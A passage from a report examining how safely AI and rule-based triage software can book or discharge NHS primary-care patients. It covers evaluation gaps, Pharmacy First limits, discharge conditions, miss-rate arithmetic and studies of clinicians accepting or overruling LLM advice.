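| Length of a GP appointment | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |

Peak-hour phone calls also fell by 47%, and the software allocated 91% of appointments without involving staff or clinicians. These are large improvements, and patients would notice waiting three days instead of 11. The 91% is a share of appointments, not all requests, so it doesn't show how many people the software sent to a pharmacy or advised to look after themselves.

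It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the software, because the evaluation compared one practice with its own past, and the practice lengthened its GP appointments as well as changing its triage. It also delivered 8% more appointments per working day without hiring anyone. If every appointment had grown from 10 to 15 minutes, the same staff would have provided about 62% more appointment time. The actual increase was probably smaller, because not every appointment is with a GP.

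Some of the extra time may have come from work the GPs no longer had to do. West Byfleet Health Centre's *Smart Triage*, a leaflet for patients of three practices that adopted the system in January 2026, says a GP used to spend part of each day reviewing requests. Saving that time is the main attraction of removing prior review.

Published figures for The Groves also disagree. Slides on the website of BCS, the British professional body for computing, give the reduction in same-day requests as 32%. The other source's fall from 62% to 19% of requests is a drop of 43 percentage points, or about 69% in relative terms. The two sources may have measured different things.

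### What The Groves figures leave out about harm

The fall in same-day requests does not show that the triage was safe. iatroX's *Autonomous AI Triage in the NHS*, a blog post from a company that sells a reference tool to clinicians, interprets it as a sign of less over-triage. That is plausible, because when patients can only get an appointment by ringing at 8am, many will ask to be seen that day for lack of a better option.

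The same fall could also include some under-triage. About 43 of every 100 requests moved from a same-day appointment to something later. If one of those 43 patients had needed to be seen that day, the access figures in the table would be the same. Detecting under-triage would require following up the patients who waited.

Unity Insights examined acceptability, implementation, effectiveness and health inequalities. Health Tech World's list of key findings gives no count of missed emergencies, hospital admissions or deaths. iatroX claims that the evaluation "found no safety concerns" and that the software correctly escalated urgent cases, but it doesn't say how anyone checked or how many cases there were. It also concedes that five months at a single practice cannot prove the system safe for every kind of patient. The published accounts therefore support the claim that access improved at The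 Groves, but no numerical claim about safety.

Under-triage has different consequences in a system that books appointments than in one that discharges people. A patient whom Smart Triage wrongly treats as routine still sees a clinician, typically about three days later at The Groves. That delay is rarely dangerous for an ear infection but could be very dangerous for appendicitis, where the patient's safety would depend on whether the safety-netting advice was clear enough to make her seek help sooner.

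In Care Opinion's *Rapid Health www forms* (2025), a patient of The Groves describes filling in a long questionnaire and mostly answering "none of the above". A hospital had suggested a blood pressure check with the GP, but the form had no space to say so. One complaint can't show how common this problem is. A receptionist would have understood the request in one sentence, though, and a form that can't record a simple reason for getting in touch may also fail to record an important symptom.

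Smart Triage has since spread well beyond The Groves. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* reports that more than a million patients can now use the tool through the App. It also cites shorter waits, fewer calls, an average triage time of three and a half minutes, and happier patients and clinicians. These are again access and satisfaction outcomes. The figure of a million doesn't show how many patients have used the tool or been triaged safely by it.

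According to Rapid Health (2026), the company defines and maintains the clinical logic centrally. A correction can therefore reach every practice at once, which is an advantage over retraining hundreds of receptionists. A faulty rule would also reach every practice, and each one might see too few affected patients to notice a pattern.

### Are final decisions still subject to human review?

Smart Triage allocated 91% of appointments at The Groves without staff, and the NHS Innovation Accelerator describes it as "fully autonomous". That doesn't fit the statement by Shaw and colleagues, a team from Oxford and the research organisation RAND Europe evaluating AI triage in the NHS, that final decisions remain subject to human review.

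Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as AI. Shaw and colleagues describe systems that often combine machine learning with fixed clinical rules. Smart Triage is sold as AI, but Rapid Health says it sets priorities using urgency rules clinicians defined. Practices may also use it differently, since it has an option for clinician oversight, according to the BCS slides.

An appointment that the software allocates without staff is autonomous triage as this report uses the term, even though a clinician provides the care that follows. The clinician assesses the patient's condition on the day of the appointment, after the patient has already waited, and cannot undo the decision that the appointment could wait.

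The statement about human review is therefore true of much of the NHS, with at least one large exception. Shaw and colleagues' more cautious statement, that fully automated triage is not widespread, is easier to defend. It may not stay true for long if more practices switch on Smart Triage in the App.

Their evaluation is due to finish at the end of January 2027, about halfway through the year in which My NHS GP should reach its first 200,000 patients. The team will interview patients, staff and other experts, observe practice staff at work, and hold workshops on what good AI triage would look like. It will also propose a framework for monitoring these tools. The findings should help explain how people use AI triage and whom it excludes, and could still influence the national rollout. The study is mainly about how services work, so it is unlikely to produce a reliable estimate of how often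 AI triage misses emergencies.

*AI triage in general practice*, a study listed in the ISRCTN registry, comes closer to measuring safety. It tests whether AI triage reduces delays in dealing with urgent online requests. The study uses the AI in PATCHS, a different online consultation system, so its results will not settle whether Smart Triage is safe. iatroX describes what appears to be the same study as covering 40 practices, half using the AI and half serving as controls.

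The study has control practices, which is a major improvement on the evaluation at The Groves. But it counts delays only in requests that practice staff defined as urgent, so it misses the delay when the AI and the staff both mistake a dangerous illness for a minor one.

Researchers at the University of Oxford also plan to test a triage system that uses patients' medical histories to help GP teams prioritise same-day care. This could provide relevant information that questionnaires often miss. For example, a patient with a sore throat may not think to mention chemotherapy, but their medical record will usually include it.

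### Automated calls and rapid review

Automated telephone calls have so far progressed most in narrower jobs than first-contact triage. Brodeur and colleagues describe the agents made by Hippocratic AI, an American company, as limited to low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks, with a nurse to take over when necessary. Success in such calls is evidence that patients will talk to a machine and that it can follow a script, but only weak evidence that it can recognise an unexpected emergency.

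Dora, which phones patients after cataract surgery, has a harder task, but still an easier one than a general triage line. Before the call begins, the hospital knows who the patient is, which operation they had and when. A short list of questions about pain, redness and eyesight can cover most of the complications that matter. Even very high sensitivity for those complications would not show that an automated system could detect a heart attack in someone who calls about indigestion.

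Follow-up calls are also easier to check for safety. If Dora wrongly clears a patient whose eye then gets worse, the patient will probably return to the hospital that operated. Staff there can count these unplanned returns and compare them with the number among patients a nurse telephoned. Mistakes by a general triage line are harder to track, because its patients could have almost any condition and seek help almost anywhere.

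Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, handles a wider range of questions and has a different safeguard. Brodeur and colleagues report that a physician must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes, and they cite an evaluation that found this kind of service feasible and generally safe. The physician's review is a retrospective audit, because the patient has already read the reply, but it is quick enough to help the same patient. A 15-minute delay would be acceptable for most rashes and coughs, but too long after bad advice about a stroke. Because a doctor must read everything the chatbot writes, Mo saves much less labour than Smart Triage.

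### Why harmed patients may be missing from the data

Suppose a 58-year-old woman tells a triage service that she has had indigestion since breakfast. The software advises an antacid and ends the contact. That evening the pain spreads to her jaw, her husband calls an ambulance, and the hospital treats her for a heart attack. The ambulance service records an emergency call and the hospital records a heart attack, but the triage service's records show only a completed contact with a patient who did not use the service again.

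The service can learn of its mistake only if someone connects these records. The hospital doctors may not know that she used an app that morning, and they have little reason to ask while they are treating her. She may not complain, because she may blame herself for describing the pain badly or assume that nobody could have known. If she had died at home, there might be nobody who knew what the software had told her. The hospital would probably write to her GP about the heart attack, but the letter would not describe the triage.

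The same woman would improve some of the service's access figures, because she did not ring the surgery, take up an appointment or return for a second one. At The Groves, 70% fewer patients needed a repeat appointment. Health Tech World attributes this to patients getting the right care the first time, which may well be the main reason. But patients who go to a hospital instead, or give up, don't need a repeat appointment at the practice either, so this kind of measure doesn't distinguish them from patients who were cured.

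People who never finish the questions are harder still to find. In the AMIE study, 14 of the 114 people who started a chat did not complete it, and the researchers could identify them because they had recruited every participant by phone. On a public website, someone who becomes confused or too breathless to type may just close the page. Nobody can classify that case as under-triage because the software never gave a disposition, yet the service has failed a patient who may be seriously ill.

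Complaints and incident reports will reveal some of these cases, but far from all. To find more, iatroX suggests tracking patients who return on the same day with worse symptoms, and those who attend an emergency department within 24 hours of being triaged as non-urgent. Both measures would catch the woman with the heart attack if the practice could see the hospital's records. A 24-hour limit would miss an infection that takes three days to become dangerous, or a cancer diagnosed months late.

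Longer follow-up is possible, as Campbell and colleagues showed by following patients for 28 days in the ESTEEM trial, and Brodeur and colleagues by reviewing records after eight weeks. Two people who had used AMIE missed their appointments, and the researchers found that both had later seen their doctor and come to no harm. A clinic can follow up 100 of its own patients by reading their notes, but a service with a million potential users would need automatic links to hospital and death records.

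Even with those links, somebody has to decide which bad outcomes the triage caused. Some patients become seriously ill after good advice because their symptoms at the time gave no warning. Counting every later admission as an error would exaggerate the harm, and counting only the errors that the service's own staff recognise would understate it. A comparison group of patients triaged by a nurse or receptionist helps, because some of them will also worsen unexpectedly. If the two groups were similar to begin with, but admissions after self-care advice are more common with the software than with the staff, the software is probably missing something.

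## When is it safe to end a contact without a clinician?

Because a triage service may never find out about its mistakes, it has to decide in advance which contacts software may end with self-care advice. England has made a similar decision for pharmacists. Under Pharmacy First, which started in January 2024, pharmacists assess seven common conditions that people often take to a GP, then treat the patient or give self-care advice without involving a doctor.

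Each condition has limits. Practice365's *Pharmacy First* lists sore throat from age five, sinusitis from 12, shingles from 18, and uncomplicated urinary infections only in women aged 16 to 64. The other three conditions are impetigo, infected insect bites and children's middle ear infections. A pharmacist may treat an infected insect bite, but has to send a patient with a tick bite and the bullseye rash of Lyme disease elsewhere, according to Community Pharmacy England's *Pharmacy First service* (2023). The conditions added when pharmacist prescribers joined the service in October 2026 also have limits. Migraine, for example, qualifies only if it is infrequent and the patient is between 18 and 64.

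### How a pharmacist handles a sore throat

Training Matters' *Clinical pathways* gives the order of the sore throat assessment. The pharmacist first looks for signs of serious illness, then for certain other infections, possible cancer and weakened immunity, and only then works out a FeverPAIN score. FeverPAIN helps to judge whether streptococcal bacteria are causing the sore throat. It gives one point for each of the following:

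- fever in the past 24 hours
- pus on the tonsils
- seeking help within three days of the first symptoms
- severely inflamed tonsils
- no cough or runny nose

NHS England's *Sore throat phenoxymethylpenicillin patient group direction Pharmacy First* (2023), the written instruction that lets pharmacists supply penicillin without a prescription, specifies an action for each score.

| FeverPAIN score | Action |
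|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | No antibiotic; return after a week if no better |
| 2 or 3 | No antibiotic; return within 3–5 days if no better |
| 4 or 5, mild symptoms | Return within 3–5 days if no better |
| 4 or 5, severe symptoms | Consider an antibiotic |

That version expired at the end of September 2025. NHS England's *Sore throat erythromycin patient group direction pharmacy first* (2025) is now in force. It covers pregnant patients who are allergic to penicillin, and has the same scores and nearly the same red flags.

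Pharmacy First is a good precedent for setting firm limits on a small decision, but a weaker one for letting telephone software make that decision, because a registered professional makes each decision and is accountable for it, usually with the patient in the room. Community Pharmacy BLMK-N's *Guidance for Pharmacy Staff* (2026), from a local pharmacy body, tells staff to check for confusion, breathlessness, noisy breathing, a raised heart rate and a drop in blood pressure before the patient fills in a form. A telephone system can include questions about the first three, but it can't measure heart rate or blood pressure. Even pharmacists may not assess any of the seven conditions by telephone, although they may give telephone advice on other minor illnesses after a referral. They may assess six of the seven by video, but not middle ear infections, which require looking inside the ear with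 an otoscope.

FeverPAIN has the same problem, because two of its five points depend on seeing the tonsils, but it still has some use by telephone. A caller who scores no more than one of the other three points cannot score above 3 in total, so he doesn't need an antibiotic whatever his tonsils look like. A caller who scores two or three of them might reach 4, and if his symptoms are severe, someone should look at his throat. The score helps decide who needs antibiotics but cannot rule out a closing airway, so the red-flag questions come first.

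### Seven conditions for a discharge

Software working without a clinician needs a similar boundary. Some of the conditions below are stricter than Pharmacy First's, because a pharmacist can notice things the rules don't cover.

A contact can end without a clinician only if the complaint is on an agreed list. A sore throat is a good candidate because its dangerous causes are fairly few and well known. They include epiglottitis (a swelling that can block the airway), quinsy (an abscess beside the tonsil), diphtheria, sepsis and cancer, and a designer can write questions for each. Abdominal pain has far more causes, and many of the dangerous ones start mildly. If the software can't match a caller's problem to the list, it should pass the call to a clinician rather than choose the nearest match.

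Every required red-flag question must have an explicit "no". A caller who hasn't mentioned her breathing has not ruled out a breathing problem. The sore-throat vignette in the ChatGPT Health test counts as a clear case for home care because, according to *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, "every red flag for complicated pharyngitis is explicitly absent".

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, give the example of a 41-year-old woman who reports a headache that began the day before. She doesn't mention that it reached its worst within seconds, which can mean bleeding around the brain. The model doesn't ask, and assigns her to routine follow-up. The researchers, several of whom work for the company Atman Labs, also cite a test of 1,000 simulated headache consultations. The models classed 5.2% of cases as not yet decidable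 when they had the full history, and only 13.8% when they had 20% of it. Designers should therefore not rely on the model to judge whether it has enough information to decide. The software can mark missing answers as unknown, as Vstorm plans for ALLMTS, and a fixed rule can block discharge while any required answer is unknown.

It is safe to end a contact without a clinician only if nothing about the patient makes an ordinary complaint riskier or the usual advice unsafe. Infants can't describe their symptoms and can deteriorate quickly, and the Pharmacy First sore throat pathway excludes children under five. Pregnancy changes which medicines are safe. NHS England initially included ibuprofen in the self-care advice in its direction for pregnant patients, but later removed it. Pharmacy First lets pharmacists see pregnant adults with sore throats, so excluding them all from automated discharge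 is cautious, but it has little downside.

Weakened immunity is harder to establish. NHS England's definition of severe immunosuppression has more than a dozen entries, one of which covers anyone who took a high dose of steroids for over a week in the past month. Few of those people would answer yes to "Is your immune system weakened?", so the software has to ask about particular treatments or read the patient's record. If the patient consents, pharmacists must check the GP record unless they have a good reason not to.

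A repeat contact about the same problem should also go to a clinician, because the illness is not following the course that the earlier advice assumed. Pharmacists get a similar warning about customers who keep buying throat lozenges, since this can be a sign of cancer. Software that treats every session as a new patient would miss these repeat contacts.

Two further exclusions apply because self-care advice can be dangerous even when physical symptoms are mild. One is a safeguarding concern, meaning signs that a child or vulnerable adult may be suffering abuse or neglect. Self-care advice may leave the patient with the person hurting them, who may also be the caller. The other is a mental health crisis, which ChatGPT Health's crisis alert did not reliably detect.

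The answers must be consistent. If a man says he can swallow normally but later says he hasn't drunk anything since yesterday, at least one answer is wrong or incomplete. The software should read both back and ask again. If the answers still conflict, it should escalate, because it cannot determine which is correct. The same applies when an answer contradicts the medical record.

A model's confidence should not replace any of these conditions. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an autonomous primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters when its confidence was above a set level, and in 87.0% of the others. That system's confidence was somewhat informative, unlike ChatGPT Health's, so low confidence is a reasonable extra trigger for escalation, but high confidence doesn't justify skipping a question.

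The patient must be able to understand the advice and act on it. A caller may speak too little English to follow it, or have nobody to drive them to hospital at night. Living alone also matters, because confusion is a red flag in a sore throat and confused people are unlikely to notice it in themselves.

The software must give safety-netting advice, and the patient must repeat it back. *Self-Care Needs a Clinical Safety Net* argues that telling patients to see a doctor if they get worse leaves them to decide what "worse" means. Better advice describes how the illness should progress, how long it should last, which symptoms need earlier help and where to get that help. Under guidelines for sore throat, for example, patients should seek help if symptoms worsen rapidly, don't start to improve after a week, or make them feel very unwell. In *Safety-netting strategies for primary and emergency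 care*, Swedish patients, carers and clinicians developed strategies that included asking the patient to repeat the advice, known as teach-back.

Finally, the patient needs a way to seek help again. Advice to do so is useless if the line is closed, or if a returning caller has to repeat the automated assessment that ended in self-care advice the day before. Pharmacy First partly provides for this. The pharmacy tells the patient's GP practice about the consultation by the next working day, and NHS North East London's *NHS Pharmacy First Service updates* describes a clearer entry point for patients whose sore throat has not improved after a few days of self-care.

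### The sore-throat call, with and without carbimazole

Suppose two 34-year-old men ring an automated line. Each has had a sore throat for two days, with a cough and no fever. Their answers are identical except that one takes no regular medicines and the other takes carbimazole for an overactive thyroid.

| Condition | No regular medicines | Takes carbimazole |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint on the list | Yes | Yes |
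| Red flags | "No" to every question | "No" to every question |
| Excluding facts | None | Carbimazole |
| Consistent answers | Yes | Not needed |
| Able to understand and act | Yes; his partner is at home | Not needed |
| Safety-netting | He repeats it back correctly | Advice for the wait only |
| Route to return | Direct number to a nurse | Not needed |
| Disposition | Self-care | Urgent referral to a prescriber |

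In both calls, the software asks whether he has trouble breathing, makes a noise when he breathes in, drools, can't swallow liquids, has a muffled voice or can't open his mouth fully. It also asks about a rash, neck pain, lumps, bleeding in the mouth and feeling very unwell. He can report these signs himself, but he can't reliably report others on NHS England's list, such as a displaced uvula.

If he takes no medicines, he scores one FeverPAIN point for ringing within three days. Because no one has examined his tonsils, his total could be from 1 to 3, so the software uses the shorter of the two return times. It tells him to ring the nurse if he is no better in three to five days, or at once if he develops any of the symptoms it asked about. It then sends him the same advice by text.

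The man on carbimazole feels no worse, but the drug occasionally causes agranulocytosis, a severe loss of the white blood cells that fight infection, and a sore throat can be the first sign. NHS England tells pharmacists to refer anyone on such a drug urgently to a prescriber. He needs a blood test, so the software rules out self-care, arranges the referral and tells him when to go to hospital instead of waiting for the referral.

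He might say that he takes "something for my thyroid" because he can't remember the name, or the speech recogniser might turn "carbimazole" into another word. If the software treats an unrecognised medicine as no medicine, it will wrongly send him home with the same advice as the other man, but he will reach a clinician if it treats the medicine as unknown.

### Does safety-netting work?

Safety-netting probably helps patients use services more sensibly, but whether it prevents harm after a missed serious illness is much less certain. *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children* (Burvenich, Bos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 30 studies from 11 countries. Compared with usual care, written advice on paper reduced the odds of an antibiotic prescription by 34% and the odds of a return visit by 26%. Videos, websites and spoken advice seemed to improve parents' knowledge,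 but paper did not clearly do so. The review rated the certainty of the evidence on antibiotic prescribing as low or very low.

Return visits may have fallen because parents stopped bringing back children who were recovering normally, or because some parents kept a child at home who needed to return. The review's main outcomes did not include missed serious illness, so we can't tell from it which happened. The children had also come to a clinic or emergency department, whereas an automated line would give the same advice to parents of children nobody had examined.

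Clinicians often give safety-netting advice poorly. Edwards, Caddick and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations*, studied recordings of 96 telephone consultations with 20 GPs in south-west England. The GPs gave safety-netting advice in 58 of them (60%), but only four consultations included anything in writing. About a third of the pieces of advice were entirely generic, such as telling patients to come back if there were problems. GPs gave advice for 51% of the problems they assessed first in a consultation, but only 22% of those they assessed third or later.

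Patients' memories of the advice were unreliable. Of the 55 patients who had received it, 38 remembered receiving it, and of the 35 who had not, 13 believed that they had. A patient survey would therefore have given nearly the right total, 51 instead of 55, but would have been wrong about many of the individuals. It is also easier to remember that advice was given than to remember what it was. Patients resisted the advice in 24 of the 93 instances, for example by saying they would try to sort the problem out themselves.

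*Safety netting advice for respiratory tract infections in out-of-hours primary care*, a study of video recordings, found that GPs gave less of this advice when they did not prescribe an antibiotic. Those patients are the most like the callers whom software would discharge. Software can give specific advice at the end of every call, send it in writing and keep a record. It could quite easily be more consistent than the GPs in these studies, though that doesn't ensure that patients follow the advice.

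GPs can also arrange follow-up, a second safeguard that a discharge lacks. It happens whether or not the patient recognises that he is getting worse. In the telephone study, GPs arranged some kind of follow-up, including appointments and blood tests, for 64% of problems and gave safety-netting advice for 43%.

An automated follow-up call could restore some of that protection cheaply, but it has to reach the patient in time. In *Evaluation of Interventions and the Impact of Pharmacist Consultations*, a study of minor ailments in Brazil, 148 of 227 patients (65%) completed a follow-up questionnaire one week after seeing a pharmacist. If a service had wrongly discharged 25 seriously ill people, a call with the same response rate would reach about 16 of them, assuming the sickest answered as often as everyone else. A call after a week would be far too late for epiglottitis and might be late for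 quinsy. Neither the Brazilian study nor the telephone study tested whether follow-up calls prevent harm, so a service shouldn't assume that a call makes a doubtful discharge safe.

### How unlikely must serious illness be?

No set of questions reduces the risk to zero, so a service has to decide how much risk justifies a referral. The answer depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that a caller has a serious illness. C_miss is the cost of discharging someone who has one, and C_over is the cost of referring someone who doesn't. Both costs include harm and inconvenience as well as money. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

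cost of discharging = p × C_miss

cost of referring = (1 − p) × C_over

Discharging is better only when its expected cost is lower:

p × C_miss < (1 − p) × C_over

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p < C_over ÷ (C_over + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a needless referral, the software should refer any caller whose chance of needing a clinician is above 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. For example, it should refer a caller who has a 99.8% chance of being fine.

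| How much worse a miss is | Discharge only if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| 100 times | about 1% |
| 1,000 times | about 0.1% |
| 10,000 times | about 0.01% |

The ratio of 1,000 is only an illustration. Sivanathan and colleagues describe missing a bleed around the brain as worse than an unnecessary scan "by orders of magnitude", which would fit any row of the table. Choosing a ratio is partly a moral decision, and the arithmetic doesn't settle who should make it. But every discharge rule accepts some number of needless referrals to avoid a miss, so a service applies a ratio even if it never states one.

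In the made-up figures for the symptom checker, the vomiting 52-year-old's chance of a bleeding stomach fell to about 0.4% after she denied coffee-ground vomit. That is still four times the 0.1% threshold, so she should see or speak to a clinician.

If safety-netting brought half of all missed patients back before they came to harm, the average miss would do half as much harm and the threshold would double to about 0.2%. The evidence doesn't support that or any other figure, so a cautious service would set its threshold as if safety-netting had no effect.

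The formula also assumes that each extra referral adds the same burden, however many there are. But needless referrals fill appointments that sicker patients need, so C_over rises as a clinic gets busier. A service with no free appointments might reasonably accept slightly riskier discharges than one with plenty, though adding appointments would be better.

### The same software with different callers

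A service can count how many of the people it discharged turned out to need urgent care, although it can't observe an individual caller's true risk. As with Verily's assistant, that figure depends on the mix of callers. The table shows the results for 100,000 contacts if the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%.

| | 0.5% urgent | 3% urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Callers who need urgent care | 500 | 3,000 |
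| Of these, discharged by mistake | 25 | 150 |
| Other callers discharged | 69,650 | 67,900 |
| All discharges | 69,675 | 68,050 |
| Misses among discharges | 1 in 2,787 | 1 in 454 |

The same software has a miss rate of 0.04% when 0.5% of callers are urgent, which is under the 0.1% threshold, and 0.22% when 3% are urgent, which is more than twice the threshold. To stay under 0.1%, it would need a sensitivity of about 86% for the lower-risk group and nearly 98% for the higher-risk group.

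The main argument for a list of permitted complaints is that the miss rate depends on the share of callers who need urgent care. A service might prove its software safe for sore throats and colds, then add abdominal pain and find that the share of urgent callers has risen sixfold. The share can also change even if the list stays the same, for example if the service starts taking calls at night or a nearby clinic closes, so a miss rate measured on last year's callers may not apply to this year's.

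An overall miss rate can also look safe when one group is at much higher risk. Suppose that 2,000 of the 69,675 discharged callers had weakened immunity, and that 20 of the 25 misses were among them. Their miss rate would be 1 in 100, ten times the threshold. If the software referred them to a clinician instead, it would discharge only 3% fewer callers, and the miss rate for the rest would fall to about 1 in 13,500. Excluding a group works best when it is small but accounts for a large share of the danger, and the software can reliably identify its members.

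Making the software more cautious with everyone is a much less targeted remedy. If a stricter setting raised sensitivity from 95% to 98% in the lower-risk group but cut specificity from 70% to 60%, it would prevent 15 misses and create 9,950 extra needless referrals, or about 660 for each miss prevented. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 660 times as bad as a needless referral.

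### How many discharges would prove it?

A service that sees no misses may be safe, or it may not have looked at enough patients. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no misses in n discharges is (1 − r)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 2,000, the service needs enough discharges that a rate of 1 in 2,000 would produce no misses only 5% of the time:

(1 − 1/2,000)^n = 0.05

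The solution is 5,990, so the service would have to follow up about 6,000 discharges and find no misses. A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. After n discharges without a miss, the highest plausible miss rate is about 3 ÷ n.

By that rule, small studies prove very little. None of the 148 patients who completed the Brazilian questionnaire had got worse, but that is consistent with a rate of up to 2%. The study has no information about the 79 who didn't complete it, and one or two of them could easily have been in hospital. With the same response rate, a service would have to discharge about 9,200 people to follow up 6,000, and a miss among the other 3,200 would not appear in its results.

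Following up 6,000 discharges is enough only if there are no misses. If there is one, the service needs about 9,500 followed-up discharges to support the same claim. The software in the example above has a true miss rate of 1 in 2,787, which meets the target of 1 in 2,000, but it would have only a 12% chance of getting through 6,000 discharges without a miss. To have a good chance of showing that it meets the target, the service would have to follow up more than 100,000 discharges. A trial of 6,000 is therefore likely to succeed only if the software has a miss rate far below the target.

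The evidence also applies only to the conditions and software the service tested. Results from 6,000 discharged patients with sore throats are weak evidence about earache, so proving safety separately for each of seven conditions would take 42,000 discharges. If the developer replaces the underlying language model, as Google did halfway through the AMIE study, the old results may no longer apply and the count should probably start again. Fixed question trees have an advantage because they change less often and a reviewer can see exactly what has changed.

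A national service would reach these numbers quickly, but finding out what happened to people afterwards is much harder. At its April 2024 rate, NHS 111 online ends 6,000 sessions with self-care advice in less than four days.

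## Does review by a clinician catch the system's errors?

Following up thousands of discharged patients is slow, so many services rely on a clinician to check the software's decisions instead. How many errors the clinician catches depends on what they see, how long they have, and whether the patient has already acted on the advice.

| Type of review | What the clinician sees | Time available | Can it protect this patient? |
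|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | A summary, sometimes with the transcript | Minutes or hours, while the patient waits | Yes, if the wait is short |
| Live supervision | The conversation as it happens | Seconds | Yes |
| Retrospective audit | The record, sometimes with a recording or the later outcome | As long as the service will pay for | Rarely |
| Review on request | Whatever the patient says when asking for help | Depends on staffing | Only if someone asks |

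Live supervision gives the clinician the most information, but it saved no labour at the Boston clinic, which needed a doctor for every AMIE chat. Review on request takes little clinician time, but a patient whom the software wrongly reassures has no reason to ask for it. Prior review is the only type that could save much labour and still stop an error before it reaches the patient, provided that clinicians recognise wrong advice.

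### Doctors who accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

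Physicians offered sound ChatGPT recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those offered some flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. Half of the second group's recommendations were still sound, so if the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The effect on triage reviewers could be larger, because they have to read a recommendation to approve it, while only about 70% of the study's participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

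The trial's error rate was also far higher than a working service would tolerate. Frequent errors give physicians a reason to be suspicious, whereas a reviewer who has just approved 200 correct dispositions has little reason to doubt the next one. An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, deliberately built up that trust. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

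The effect looks smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, 38 times from right to wrong and 29 times from wrong to right. The 38 harmful switches are 7% of all assessments, but in many assessments the AI gave no wrong advice. The experts therefore accepted wrong advice more often than 7% of the time when they received it. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

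Warnings may help clinicians catch errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three different LLMs. That group scored 7.6 points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

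Other LLMs may detect planted errors more easily than errors they would make themselves. For example, most of the six models' answers to the symptom-only asthma vignette were not urgent enough, so a traffic light based on three of those models might well have shown green.

### Doctors who overrule correct advice

A reviewer can also reject advice that was right. Chanda, Wies and colleagues measured both this mistake and the acceptance of wrong advice in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them an LLM's answer with its sources and let them revise their own answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

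In 171 cases, the physician was wrong at first and the LLM was right. The physician adopted the correct answer in 110 of these (64.3%). In another 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong, and the physician kept the correct answer in 31 (64.6%). Physicians made the wrong choice about a third of the time in both situations. Accuracy improved overall because the LLM was right much more often than it was wrong.

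The LLM's sources strongly influenced physicians. When the LLM's answer was wrong but physicians thought at least one source supported it, they kept the correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the LLM's answer. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

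Even so, citing a guideline beside each disposition could make a triage tool's mistakes more convincing. If a summary omitted the carbimazole, a sore-throat guideline would fully support sending that patient home.

Physicians can also be badly wrong before they see any advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, only 12% of physicians initially made the correct choice, which was to give aspirin to a patient with chest pain and send him to the emergency department. Another 62% chose an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 26% chose a return visit in a week. Some said they were reassured because the symptoms had gone away. This was a single case with subtle changes on the heart tracing, but it shows how a reviewer might downgrade a correct emergency referral.

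*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 real visits to an American virtual urgent care clinic. K Health's software interviewed each patient and recommended a diagnosis and treatment, and then a physician saw the patient by video. Expert reviewers rated the software's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the software's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions potentially harmful.

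K Health funded the study, its employees took part in the rating, and the raters knew which recommendations came from the software. The physicians had to scroll down to find the software's recommendations, so many may never have seen them or had a chance to overrule them. The sample left out 133 visits in which the software withheld its recommendations because it was unsure whether the patient needed emergency care.

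The software seemed better at identifying critical red flags, while the physicians were better at adapting when new information came up during the visit. The physicians could adapt because they were talking to the patient, whereas a reviewer reading a summary is not.

One proposed safeguard is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the software's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer first, 82% when they answered first, and 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but the group that saw the AI's answer first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

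The AI alone averaged 87%, so seeing its answer early usually helped, and this isn't strong evidence against having clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The trial also found that, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, but only 3% when the AI had. A service that wants an independent second opinion from an LLM should therefore generate it before the LLM sees the clinician's answer.

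### Google's guardrailed AMIE

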